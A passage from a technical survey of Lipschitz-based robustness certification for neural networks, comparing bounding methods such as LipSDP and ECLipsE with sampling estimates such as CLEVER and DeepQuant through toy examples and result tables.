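
The inputs of the two units always differ by 1, so the rule implies that the difference between their outputs never changes and the lead is constant. The program would therefore accept any positive number as an upper bound. But the lead falls from 2 to 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the bounds from this version almost coincide with a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but because the rule is false, this closeness is not evidence that the bounds are accurate. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do not use the rule.

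All versions of LipSDP use the ℓ2 norm. Multiplying their bound by the square root of the number of inputs gives a bound for ℓ∞ changes to the input, but for a 784-pixel MNIST image this makes the bound 28 times as large.

### One layer at a time

LipSDP puts the whole network into one large matrix, which becomes expensive for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani replace it with a series of small problems, one per layer, and use the ball to narrow the limits on the slopes. ECLipsE-Gen-Local repeats four steps at each hidden layer:

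1. Bound how fast each unit's input can change as the network's input moves.
2. Multiply this rate by the ball's radius. This gives a range around the value that the unit receives at the centre of the ball.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function within that range.
4. Choose the layer's multipliers, using only its own weights and those of the next layer, and summarise all the layers so far in a "messenger matrix". The next layer's rates come from this matrix.

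In the toy network with d = 0.9, the second hidden unit's input is −1 at the centre and changes at a rate of 1, so it ranges from −1.9 to −0.1. A ReLU's slope is 0 throughout this range, so the unit contributes nothing to the final bound, which is 1.

The method has three variants. Acc chooses a multiplier for each unit, Fast chooses one per layer, and CF calculates one per layer from a formula, without optimisation. Xu and Sivaranjani compared them with LipSDP on random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs, using an ℓ2 ball of radius 1. The table shows two of the networks, both with 60 units per layer. The LipSDP bounds are global, while the bounds in the last three rows hold only inside the ball.

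| Method | Bound, 15 layers | Seconds | Bound, 25 layers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4,524 | – | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 16.2 | 101 | 7.9 | 417 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 34.6 | 44 | 30.6 | 186 |
| Acc | 28.3 | 41 | 0.002 | 36 |
| Fast | 35.0 | 16 | 26.9 | 34 |
| CF | 120.7 | 0.2 | 206.0 | 0.3 |

Acc's bound for the 25-layer network is thousands of times smaller than LipSDP-Neuron's, but for the 15-layer network it is larger. LipSDP-Neuron gave the smaller bound for 11 of the 20 small networks in the comparison, even though its bound has to hold everywhere and Acc's only in the ball. Choosing multipliers one layer at a time can loosen the bound more than restricting it to the ball tightens it. Both bounds are valid inside the ball, so one can calculate both and keep the smaller.

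Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's computation as growing exponentially with the number of layers, but they measured slower growth. When they increased the depth from 5 to 25 layers of 60 units, LipSDP-Neuron's running time rose by a factor of 111, close to the 125 expected from cubic growth. The running time of their own method grows roughly in proportion to depth. For a network with 60 layers of 120 units, its Acc variant took about 15 minutes and its CF variant took three seconds.

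Varying the ball's radius while keeping the network fixed shows the ball's effect most clearly. The next table does this for a random network with five layers, 128 units per layer and Leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs instead of 0. The product of the network's layer norms is 67.

| Search radius | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
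| 1/5 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 10.9 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 |

The slope at the centre of the ball is 0.235, and the local constant cannot be smaller than that, so Acc and Fast are essentially exact at the smallest radius. In a ball this small, the method can show that no unit crosses its kink, so the network is linear there. CF never gets close because it needs one of the two slope limits to be 0. Even when a unit is always on, with a slope of 1, CF allows for any slope from 0 to 1.

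The computed upper bound can rise when the ball shrinks, even though the true local Lipschitz constant cannot. For a 30-layer network, Acc's bound rose from 0.00211 at a radius of 1/125 to 0.00221 at 1/625. The bound of 0.00211 also holds for the smaller ball, so there is no reason to use 0.00221.

### Certified radii on MNIST

Xu and Sivaranjani then used their bounds to certify a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% test accuracy. They had trained it with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises steep slopes.

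For each of 20 digits, they calculated a bound with the Fast variant at eight search radii, from 1/2 down to 1/256. They divided the margin by √2 times the bound, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' first formula, and capped the result at the search radius. The largest of the eight results was the digit's certified radius. For the first digit, whose margin was about 0.97, five of the eight steps look like this:

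| Search radius | Bound on the constant | Margin / (√2 × bound) | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 59.96 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 1/8 | 58.32 | 0.0118 | 0.0118 |
| 1/32 | 47.47 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 1/64 | 34.92 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
| 1/128 | 14.29 | 0.0481 | 0.0078 |

The largest guaranteed safe radius for this digit is 0.0156, at a search radius of 1/64. The product of layer norms is 236.4, which guarantees a radius of only 0.0029.

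Over all 20 digits, the mean certified radius was 0.01223, 6.14 times the 0.00199 from the product of layer norms. Most of this improvement did not come from local information. At a search radius of 1/2, the bound was 59.96 for all 20 digits, so it hardly depended on the input. That bound alone makes every radius 3.94 times as large. Using smaller balls accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.56.

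The certified radius increased most for digits with small margins. For the digit with the smallest margin, it was about 32 times the radius computed from the product of layer norms, compared with 4.8 times for the digit with the largest margin. Under this formula, a digit with a small margin can only have a small certified radius, so the Lipschitz constant only needs to be bounded over a small ball, where the upper bound is smaller.

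Two changes might increase these radii further. The cap at the search radius determined the result for eight of the 20 digits, so trying more search radii between 1/128 and 1/32 would probably help. One could also bound each lead directly from the difference between two classes' weights, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' second formula. With the same messenger matrix, this never gives a smaller radius than the formula with √2 and may give a larger one.

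Even so, a radius of 0.0122 covers a change of only about three brightness steps in a single pixel. Xu and Sivaranjani also attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which searches the ball in small steps, much as Biggio and colleagues' attack does. When the attack could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1/2, about 40 times the mean certified radius, the network failed on 4.25% of the test digits. The attack may have missed some failures, but the certified radii are probably far below the true ones for most digits.

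The bounds did distinguish this network from one with the same architecture and ordinary training. At a search radius of 1/256, the mean bound was about 7.4 for the regularised network and 17.5 for the ordinary one. The ordinary network failed on 9.65% of digits under the same attack at radius 1/2. Two networks are too few to show how closely the bounds follow robustness in general.

The slope limits for the networks' ELU activations need checking before anyone relies on these radii. ELU returns x for positive inputs and γ(e^x − 1) for negative ones. Its slope at a negative input is γe^x, which is about 0.37γ at −1, but Xu and Sivaranjani print γ as the lower limit on the slope for any negative range. With the common choice of γ = 1, the printed limits would fix every slope at 1 and give the same bound for every ball. The published bounds vary from ball to ball, so the code presumably uses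 different limits. The paper's general rule, to take the smallest and largest slope within the range, is correct, and the certificates are valid if the code follows it.

### Attention layers

A transformer's attention layer replaces each item in a sequence, such as a word or a patch of an image, with a weighted average of all the items. The weights come from a softmax and depend on the items. Luo and colleagues cite a proof by Kim and colleagues (2021) that the usual form of this layer, dot-product self-attention, has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

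A sequence of two numbers, a and b, shows why. In the simplest version of the layer, with all weights equal to 1, the new value of b is

p·a + (1 − p)·b, where p = e^(ab) / (e^(ab) + e^(b²))

At b = 0, p is 1/2, and the new value changes at a rate of a²/4 + 1/2 as b moves. This rate is 1.5 for a = 2, 25.5 for a = 10 and about 2,500 for a = 100. A small change in b shifts the weights, which changes the new value more when the two items are further apart. The items are bounded within a ball, so a finite local constant exists there.

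Luo and colleagues list several formulas for bounding it. In Castin and colleagues' (2024) bound for a ball of radius δ around zero, n is the length of the sequence and d_K is the length of the vectors that the layer compares:

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √( ‖W_Kᵀ W_Q / √d_K‖² · δ⁴ · (4n + 1) + n )

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the layer's three weight matrices. For the two-number example with δ = 2, the bound is 20.9, while the steepest slope in that ball is about 2. The bound roughly doubles when the sequence is four times as long.

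An earlier bound by Hu and colleagues (2024) grows about sixteenfold in that case and gives 48 for the two-number example. The version that Luo and colleagues print is also too low for small inputs. It gives 0.12 in a ball of radius 0.1 around (0, 0), but the true constant there is at least 1 because the layer leaves two equal numbers unchanged.

Yudin and colleagues (2025) use the actual attention weights at an input, which can make the bound much smaller. Their formula includes a term that measures how easily the softmax weights shift. This term is zero when all the weight is on one item, small when many items share it evenly, and largest when two items have half each. At the input (2, 0) in the example, the formula gives 5.1, while the true slope is about 1.6. The formula's value depends on the input, so a guarantee for a ball requires the largest value over the whole ball.

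### Bounding the margin directly

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN certify a ball without using a Lipschitz constant. They compute lower bounds, valid throughout the ball, on the margin between the class predicted at the center and each other class. If all these bounds are positive, the predicted label is the same everywhere in the ball.

Even the simplest version of this works well on the toy network. For t between −d and d, h1 is at most d and h2 is at most max(0, d − 1). Substituting these maxima into A's lead gives a lower bound, which the table compares with the Lipschitz guarantee from the same ball.

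| Search radius d | Lower limit on the lead | Directly proved radius | Local constant | Lipschitz guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −3 | none | 4 | 0.5 |

The direct method can prove any radius below the true value of 1.25, while the local constant never guarantees more than 1. At d = 1.2, the ball includes only a short stretch of the steep section. The direct method subtracts the small fall in the lead along that stretch, but the Lipschitz guarantee assumes the lead falls at the steepest rate all the way from the centre. A Lipschitz constant also counts rises in the lead, which the direct method ignores.

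At d = 2, the direct method proves nothing, while the Lipschitz bound still guarantees a radius of 0.5. Finding the direct method's best radius requires testing several values of d.

If both calculations were exact, the direct method would find the true radius and the Lipschitz guarantee could never exceed it. In practice both use approximations, and the Lipschitz guarantee can come out ahead. Suppose that a layer rotates two numbers by 45 degrees:

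(x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2

A rotation preserves ℓ2 distances, so its norm is 1, and the product of the norms of ten such layers is also 1. Interval arithmetic, which tracks only a range for each number, gives a much looser bound. If the two inputs to a 45° rotation can each vary by ±d, the calculated range of each output is ±1.41d, and after ten such layers it is ±32d. Linear bounds avoid this loss while units stay on or stay off, but they lose some accuracy at every unit that could switch.

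The product of layer norms is most useful for networks whose training keeps each layer's norm close to 1. Once the product is known, certifying another image takes only one run of the network and one division, whereas a direct bound requires a new calculation for every ball.

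## Estimates of the safe radius from sampling and search

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can only make the estimated radius too small. A search may make it too large, because it can only find rates of change that the network really has, and the steepest one it finds is often below the true maximum.

Suppose we estimate Q for the toy network at t = 0, with a search radius of 2, by testing three other inputs:

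| Input tested | A's lead there | Fall from 2 | Rate from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| t = 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| t = 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.27 |

The estimate of Q is 1.27 instead of 2.5, so the claimed radius is 2/1.27, or about 1.57, which is larger than the true radius of 1.25.

In this network, the estimate is safe only if at least one tested input lies at t = 1.25 or beyond. Three random inputs from the ball all miss that region 54% of the time, but twenty all miss it less than 2% of the time. More samples soon solve the problem when the input is a single number, but they may not when it consists of hundreds of numbers.

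### Steep directions are hard to hit

Suppose the lead is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, so its slope is the same everywhere. In the ℓ2 norm, the lead changes fastest in one direction. A random direction is almost at right angles to that one, so the rate of change along it is typically about 1/√784, or 1/28, of the true constant. The best of a million random directions reaches only about 18% of the constant, so the estimated radius would be more than five times too large even for a network this simple.

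Weng and colleagues introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) along with their double-cone argument. It avoids this loss by sampling gradients. At each sampled input, the dual norm of the lead's gradient is the slope in the steepest direction, so there is no need to guess that direction. For the weighted sum, a single gradient gives the exact Lipschitz constant.

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with an older method by Wood and Zhang (1996), which uses the slopes between pairs of random inputs. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the older method gave an average ℓ2 radius of 8.1 for randomly chosen target classes, while CLEVER gave 1.43. An attack reached the target classes at an average distance of 1.83, so the older method's estimate was far too large.

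### How CLEVER works

In a neural network, the slope also varies from place to place, and sampled gradients may miss the steepest place. CLEVER tries to correct for this by extrapolating from the slopes it finds:

1. Draw 1,024 random inputs from the ball, calculate the slope of the lead at each one, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 inputs.
3. Fit a curve to the maxima and estimate the highest value they could ever reach.
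4. Divide the margin by that value, and cap the result at the ball's radius.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, after suitable rescaling, it belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family, because it has a finite upper end:

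share of maxima at or below y = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a

Here b sets the spread, c sets the shape, and a is the upper end of the distribution, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The fitted value of a is never below the largest slope in the sample, but it can be above or below the true constant. CLEVER can therefore underestimate the safe radius as well as overestimate it, unlike a plain search, which can only overestimate it.

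The extrapolation works only if the sampled slopes give some information about the steepest one. A ReLU network has a fixed slope on each linear piece, and a piece can be very small. If the steepest piece fills one ten-millionth of the ball, a sample of 512,000 random inputs has a 95% chance of missing it entirely, and the slopes on the other pieces may give no information about it.

Weng and colleagues draw inputs uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image. In 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of an ℓ2 ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius, so nearly all these inputs are about 5 away from the image, unless the software moves them back into the valid pixel range. The radii that CLEVER reports are mostly below 2. The samples therefore provide very little information about slopes close to the image, which matter most for the label.

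### How its scores compare with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared its scores with the distances at which Carlini and Wagner's CW attack reached a chosen target class. The table shows average ℓ2 distances for eight of the networks.

| Network | Attack, random target | CLEVER | Attack, runner-up | CLEVER |
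|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 7 layers, bounded ReLU | 1.92 | 2.57 | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

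Most of the sixteen scores in the table are below the attack distance, as a lower bound should be, but four are above it. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the runner-up class is more than twice the average distance at which the attack succeeded, so the score must exceed the true radius for at least some of those images. Averages can also hide such failures. For Inception-v3, the score was above the attack distance on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, although Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small.

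These percentages count only the errors that this attack happened to reveal, and a better attack might reveal more.

Weng and colleagues also checked the fitted curves with a standard statistical test, which found no significant misfit for at least 93% of the images in every setting. This supports the choice of curve for the sampled slopes, but it gives much less support to the estimate of a, which depends on slopes outside the sample.

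The full procedure, which uses 500 batches, takes about 24 minutes per image and target class for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3, based on reported times for one graphics card. Using 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores and cuts these times by a factor of five or more.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a network can have useless gradients without being robust. Attackers already knew this problem as gradient masking, and it had made many weak defences look strong.

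His main example rounds the input before passing it to an ordinary network:

h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c

With c = 255, this rounds each pixel up to one of the usual brightness levels, which hardly affects the network's accuracy. But h is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random input is almost certainly zero. CLEVER would then estimate a Lipschitz constant of zero and return the largest radius it can.

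A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER's theory requires one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. Suppose we do this to the toy network, with steps of 0.01 in t and ramps that take up a thousandth of each step:

| Method at t = 0, with d = 2 | Radius |
|---|---|
| Margin divided by the exact local constant of 4,000 | 0.0005 |
| True radius | about 1.25 |
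| Ten sampled slopes, none of them on a ramp | 2 (the cap) |

Ten random samples miss every ramp more than 99% of the time. If one landed on a steep ramp, the estimate would fall to 0.0005, which is safe but too small to be useful. Sampling therefore overestimates the radius only if the ramps are so narrow that every sample misses them. For an MNIST image and 512,000 samples, the ramps would have to take up less than about a billionth of each step, because a sample detects a slope if any of its 784 pixels is on a ramp.

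Goodfellow also argues that computers create such staircases anyway, because they round every number. A sigmoid unit, whose output levels off for large inputs, can become so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. He sees this as part of a wider problem, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A user with a good CLEVER score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have disappeared, because CLEVER does not report the rounding.

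Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can work around it. They round each sampled input as the network does, but calculate the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. Attackers had already used this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), to break defences based on masking.

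They tested it on a 121-layer DenseNet image network with 100 ImageNet photographs, skipping those the network misclassified. One version of the network kept only three of the eight bits in each colour value, and another compressed each photograph as a JPEG. The table gives average ℓ2 scores.

| Target class | Unmodified network | Three bits per colour | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
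| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising to the cap, so BPDA prevents the failure in Goodfellow's example. Weng and colleagues conclude that neither step makes the network more robust.

But the new scores are not lower bounds for the modified networks, because BPDA leaves out the jumps. With three bits per colour value, 64 stays at 64, while 63 becomes 32. If 1,000 values of 64 each fall by one brightness step, the photograph changes by an ℓ2 distance of only about 0.12, but the network's actual input changes by about 4. The true radius may therefore be much smaller than the score.

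The reply also does not answer part of Goodfellow's objection. Weng and colleagues note that they use the scores before softmax, which avoids flat gradients at the network's output, and that random sampling may escape small flat regions. Neither point helps if hidden units are flat across most of the ball. BPDA helps only if the user knows which step is hiding the gradient, and Goodfellow's concern about silent failures is that the user may not know.

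### Using curvature

The same reply introduces a second version of CLEVER for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. It uses the slope at the image itself, which a computer can calculate directly, and samples only the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. If b is the slope at the image and a now stands for the largest curvature in the ball, then the lead can fall by at most

b·r + ½·a·r²

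within a distance r. Setting this equal to the lead g at the image gives the radius

r = (−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a

again with a cap at the ball's radius. For a lead of 2, a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, the result is 1. A sampled curvature can be too small, just like a sampled slope, so the radius can still be too large.

On a 7-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, neither version was consistently better. For the runner-up class, the average radius was 0.026 with curvature and 0.024 without, and the curvature version gave the larger radius for 82% of images. For random targets, the average was 0.036 with curvature and 0.049 without. These averages were well below the CW attack distances, which were 0.101 for the runner-up class and 0.264 for random targets.

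### DeepQuant's search

DeepQuant, the tool by Xu and colleagues, uses no gradients at all. It looks for Q by finding the input in the ball that minimises

w(x̂) = ‖x̂ − x‖ / |s(x̂) − s(x)|

where s is the safety property. The smallest possible value of w is 1/Q, so multiplying it by s(x) gives the guaranteed radius. In the toy network with d = 2, the minimum is at t = 2, where w is 2/5 = 0.4, and the radius is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. At any other input, w is larger, and so is the radius it suggests.

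Since DeepQuant compares scores at different inputs, flat gradients do not blind it in the way they blind CLEVER. It also needs no knowledge of the network's weights. It searches by mesh adaptive direct search, a method for functions whose formula is unknown:

1. Test a set of inputs on a grid around the best input so far.
2. If none of them is better, test further inputs around it, in several directions.
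3. If either step finds an improvement, move there and possibly double the step size. Otherwise, stay put and halve it.
4. Stop when the steps become tiny or the budget of tests runs out.

The tests within each step are independent, so DeepQuant runs them on a graphics card as one batch. Batching made it 25 times faster on 1,000 images with a 16-layer MNIST network. For the ℓ∞ norm, a lower and an upper limit on each pixel are enough to keep the search inside the ball. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, DeepQuant adds a penalty to keep it there.

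Xu and colleagues base their claim that "our method can also verify the robustness" on their theorem about s(x)/Q. The theorem requires the largest rate in the ball, but mesh adaptive direct search is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where no small step gives a clear improvement. The toy network has many such points. Suppose the search starts at t = 0.5 with steps of 0.5. Every input between 0 and 1 has w = 1, so neither a step to the right nor any shorter step improves on it. The search stops there, with an estimate of 1 for Q and a radius of 2. If the first step is 1 instead, the search reaches t = 1.5, where w is 0.5, and goes on to find the true minimum at t = 2.

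DeepQuant's radius is therefore an estimate, and nothing in its output shows whether the search got stuck.

### Experiments with DeepQuant

The best evidence that the search gets close to the true maximum comes from small networks, where other tools can calculate that maximum. Xu and colleagues tested DeepQuant on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. They took their reference values from DeepGO, which searches the whole input region. DeepQuant came close to these values in all three norms with about 2,000 queries, while DeepGO needed about 13,000. Sampling 500,000 random inputs gave clearly worse results.

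DeepQuant's advantage over DeepGO may be smaller than the difference in queries suggests. Xu and colleagues describe batching as a way to reduce the number of queries, so they may count a whole batch as one query. A batch contains at least six inputs in this problem, so DeepQuant may have tested about as many inputs as DeepGO.

They also measured how long several tools took to find the range of a network's output to within 0.01. The table shows four of the ten networks.

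| Network | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO | DeepQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 inputs, 1 layer of 100 units | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s | 1.8 s |
| ReLU, 2 inputs, 6 layers of 250 units | 588 s | timeout | 15 s | 2.8 s |
| tanh, 2 inputs, 6 layers of 250 units | – | – | 15 s | 2.9 s |
| tanh, 5 inputs, 6 layers of 250 units | – | – | 2,680 s | 130 s |

DeepQuant was the fastest except on the smallest networks, but SHERLOCK and Reluplex use their running time to prove that the output cannot leave the range they report. A local search cannot confirm that its error is below 0.01 unless the true range is already known. The range it reports can also be too narrow, which is more dangerous to rely on than a range that is too wide.

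For larger networks, the correct answer was not available for comparison. On ten MNIST images, with search radii of 250 in ℓ1, 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 8 in ℓ2, DeepQuant consistently did better than a million random samples while using far fewer queries. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a million random directions would miss most of the slope even in a linear network.

Xu and colleagues then compared five ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used one photograph and changed only a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of an image of the usual size. ResNet-50 was the most robust in this test and AlexNet the least. The test shows that the tool runs on large networks, but a single patch is not enough to determine which network is more robust in general.

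They also ranked six MNIST networks by their estimated rate of change in the ℓ∞ norm, treating a lower rate as more robust:

| Network | Range over five images | Mean | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-1 | 30.4 to 93.7 | 60.6 | 97.75% |
| DNN-2 | 19.8 to 57.3 | 32.2 | 97.95% |
| DNN-3 | 69.4 to 100.3 | 84.0 | 98.38% |
| DNN-4 | 42.1 to 69.9 | 53.7 | 99.06% |
| DNN-5 | 41.2 to 82.8 | 59.5 | 99.16% |
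| DNN-6 | 64.6 to 96.9 | 77.5 | 99.41% |

Xu and colleagues recommend DNN-2 for safety-critical uses and DNN-6 where accuracy matters most. DNN-2 has the lowest rate on all five images, so its first place looks fairly reliable, but the rest of the order is less so because the rates vary so much between images. They say they evaluated 100 images, but the means in their table are exactly the averages of the five images shown. The table also omits the margins, so readers cannot convert its rates into distances.

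The last experiments searched for uncertainty examples by minimising the divergence of the network's output from the uniform distribution. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the search reduced this divergence to 0. As the radius grew from 0 to 0.5, the outputs of all six MNIST networks became much less certain. At 0.15, DNN-1 and DNN-2 did worse than the others, and one of these two is the network that Xu and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses.

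### What an estimate is good for

An input found by a search is firm evidence regardless of the search method, because anyone can run the network on it and confirm the output. If the zero-divergence image is a genuine uncertainty example, its distance from the original is an upper bound on the safe radius. DeepQuant also returns the input with the steepest rate of change it found. This input may keep the original label, but it shows which changes strongly affect the network.

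Estimates can also show how much a certificate could improve. If a search finds a rate of 2.5 and the margin is 2, no certificate based on Q for that ball can guarantee a radius greater than 0.8. When a calculated upper bound on the constant is close to the steepest rate found, both are close to the true constant.

The evidence that CLEVER ranks networks correctly is mixed. In Weng and colleagues' untargeted tests on four CIFAR-10 networks, CLEVER and the CW attack gave the same order except for the top two, which were swapped. On MNIST, the undefended 7-layer network came second under the attack and last under CLEVER. For the three ImageNet networks with random targets, the two orders were opposite, although the attack distances differed by less than 10%. Neither method gives the true radius, so a disagreement does not show which ranking is wrong. A large difference between two networks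 is probably meaningful if several methods agree on it, but a small difference in one score is not.

### Searching with a known constant

A search can give a real guarantee if it starts from a constant that is certain to be large enough. DeepGO, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), and its successor DeepAgn, which Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, both work this way. If the lead has values g₁ and g₂ at two inputs, and K is a valid Lipschitz constant, then between those inputs it cannot fall below

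(g₁ + g₂)/2 − K·(distance between them)/2

The search tests the point where the lower bound is smallest, which splits the gap between two tested points and usually raises the bound. It repeats this until the bound is close enough to the lowest value found.

For the toy network, let K be 4 and check whether the label is constant between t = 0 and t = 1.2:

| New inputs tested | Lowest lead found | Proved lower limit |
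|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| 0.825 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 0.516 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| 1.134 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two more tests, at −1.2 and −0.6, show that the other side is also safe. Seven runs of the network are thus enough to prove a safe radius of 1.2, while dividing the margin by the same constant gives only 0.5. Repeating the process on balls of different radii, chosen by bisection, narrows down the maximum safe radius.

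With several inputs, DeepAgn nests these searches, so each test of the first input requires a complete search over the others. If each search tests about seven values, five inputs require 7⁵, or about 17,000, runs, which is similar to DeepGO's 13,000 for the collision-avoidance network. An MNIST image with 784 pixels would require about 10^662 runs. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the time grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change.

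Their case studies therefore allow only a few input values to change. For a network that recognises spoken words, they found a maximum safe radius of 0.1591 when only seven of the recording's 8,000 values could change. In another study, they altered six pixels in scanned words. This limit makes the problem manageable, but the radius found for the recording doesn't cover changes to any other value.

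Unlike DeepGO, DeepAgn also handles recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and feed part of their output back in. Zhang and colleagues prove that these networks have a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs by unrolling the loop into a series of layers. On one recurrent MNIST network, DeepAgn's average radius was 0.52, compared with an attack distance of 0.84 and a radius of 0.02 from POPQORN, which calculates bounds from the weights. If DeepAgn searched over only a few pixels here too, its radius and POPQORN's apply to different sets of input changes.

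The guarantee also depends on how K is chosen. DeepAgn takes the steepest slope between the inputs it has tested so far and multiplies it by a factor above 1. This is another estimate from samples, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose that a lead is 2 everywhere except for a narrow dip to −0.4 between t = 0.64 and t = 0.76. Tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 all return 2, so the observed slope is 0, and so is any multiple of it. Even with K fixed at 4, the three tests would give a lower bound of 1 on the lead, which is wrong because the true constant is 40.

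In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, setting K to 0.1 produced a false safe radius. Values of 1 or more gave the correct radius, but the search took longer as K grew. A user with a new network does not know how large K must be. Setting K to one of the upper bounds calculated from the weights would remove this doubt, but DeepAgn would then need access to the network's internals, and a loose bound would slow the search.

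### What random samples can guarantee

Random samples support one kind of guarantee without any assumption about the network. If the slope is at most K at 512,000 independent random inputs from a ball, then with 95% confidence it exceeds K on no more than about six millionths of the ball's volume. Similarly, if all of these inputs keep the label, then with the same confidence the label changes on no more than about six millionths of the volume.

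A safe radius must hold for every input in the ball, whereas a sampling guarantee covers only most of the ball's volume. In high dimensions, most of that volume lies near the surface. For a 784-pixel image, the part of an ℓ2 ball within 98% of its radius contains only about a ten-millionth of the volume. Every input in this inner ball could have a steeper slope than the estimate, or the wrong label, without contradicting the guarantee.

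Statements about the volume of adversarial examples around an input describe robustness to random noise, which can be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues' network withstood strong noise but failed under much weaker adversarial changes. Randomized smoothing obtains a worst-case radius from random samples, but the radius applies to a new classifier that takes a vote over the original classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

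## Networks trained to have large guaranteed radii

Ordinary training rewards high scores for the right class, which steep slopes easily produce, and does nothing to keep the Lipschitz constant small. On one CIFAR-10 photograph, the ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. No proof can guarantee a radius larger than that distance for this photograph, and a bound computed by multiplying the norms of dozens of layers would guarantee a far smaller one.

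Brau and colleagues also tested a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the same photograph and found a certified radius of about 0.24. The formula with √2 gives a margin of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. To get such radii, the designer has to fix the Lipschitz constant in advance and then train the network to increase its margin.

### Layers that preserve distances

A layer is 1-Lipschitz if it never increases the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. If every layer has this property, so does the whole network. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm would achieve this, but neighbouring layers often stretch different directions the most, so the network's true Lipschitz constant could be far below 1. The radius guaranteed by assuming a constant of 1 would then be smaller than necessary.

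Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste, because they stretch every direction by exactly 1. Luo and colleagues give the short proof. If WᵀW is the identity matrix I, then

‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²

The difficulty is keeping W orthogonal during training, since an ordinary training step changes every weight a little and breaks the property. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, train a different matrix, V, and calculate W from it:

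W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

V has fewer columns than rows, and its columns must be independent. Multiplying P by itself gives P again, because VᵀV cancels in the middle, and P is symmetric. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I

So W is orthogonal for any such V, and training can change V freely. For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), then W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). W maps the input (3, 1) to (1, −3), which has the same length.

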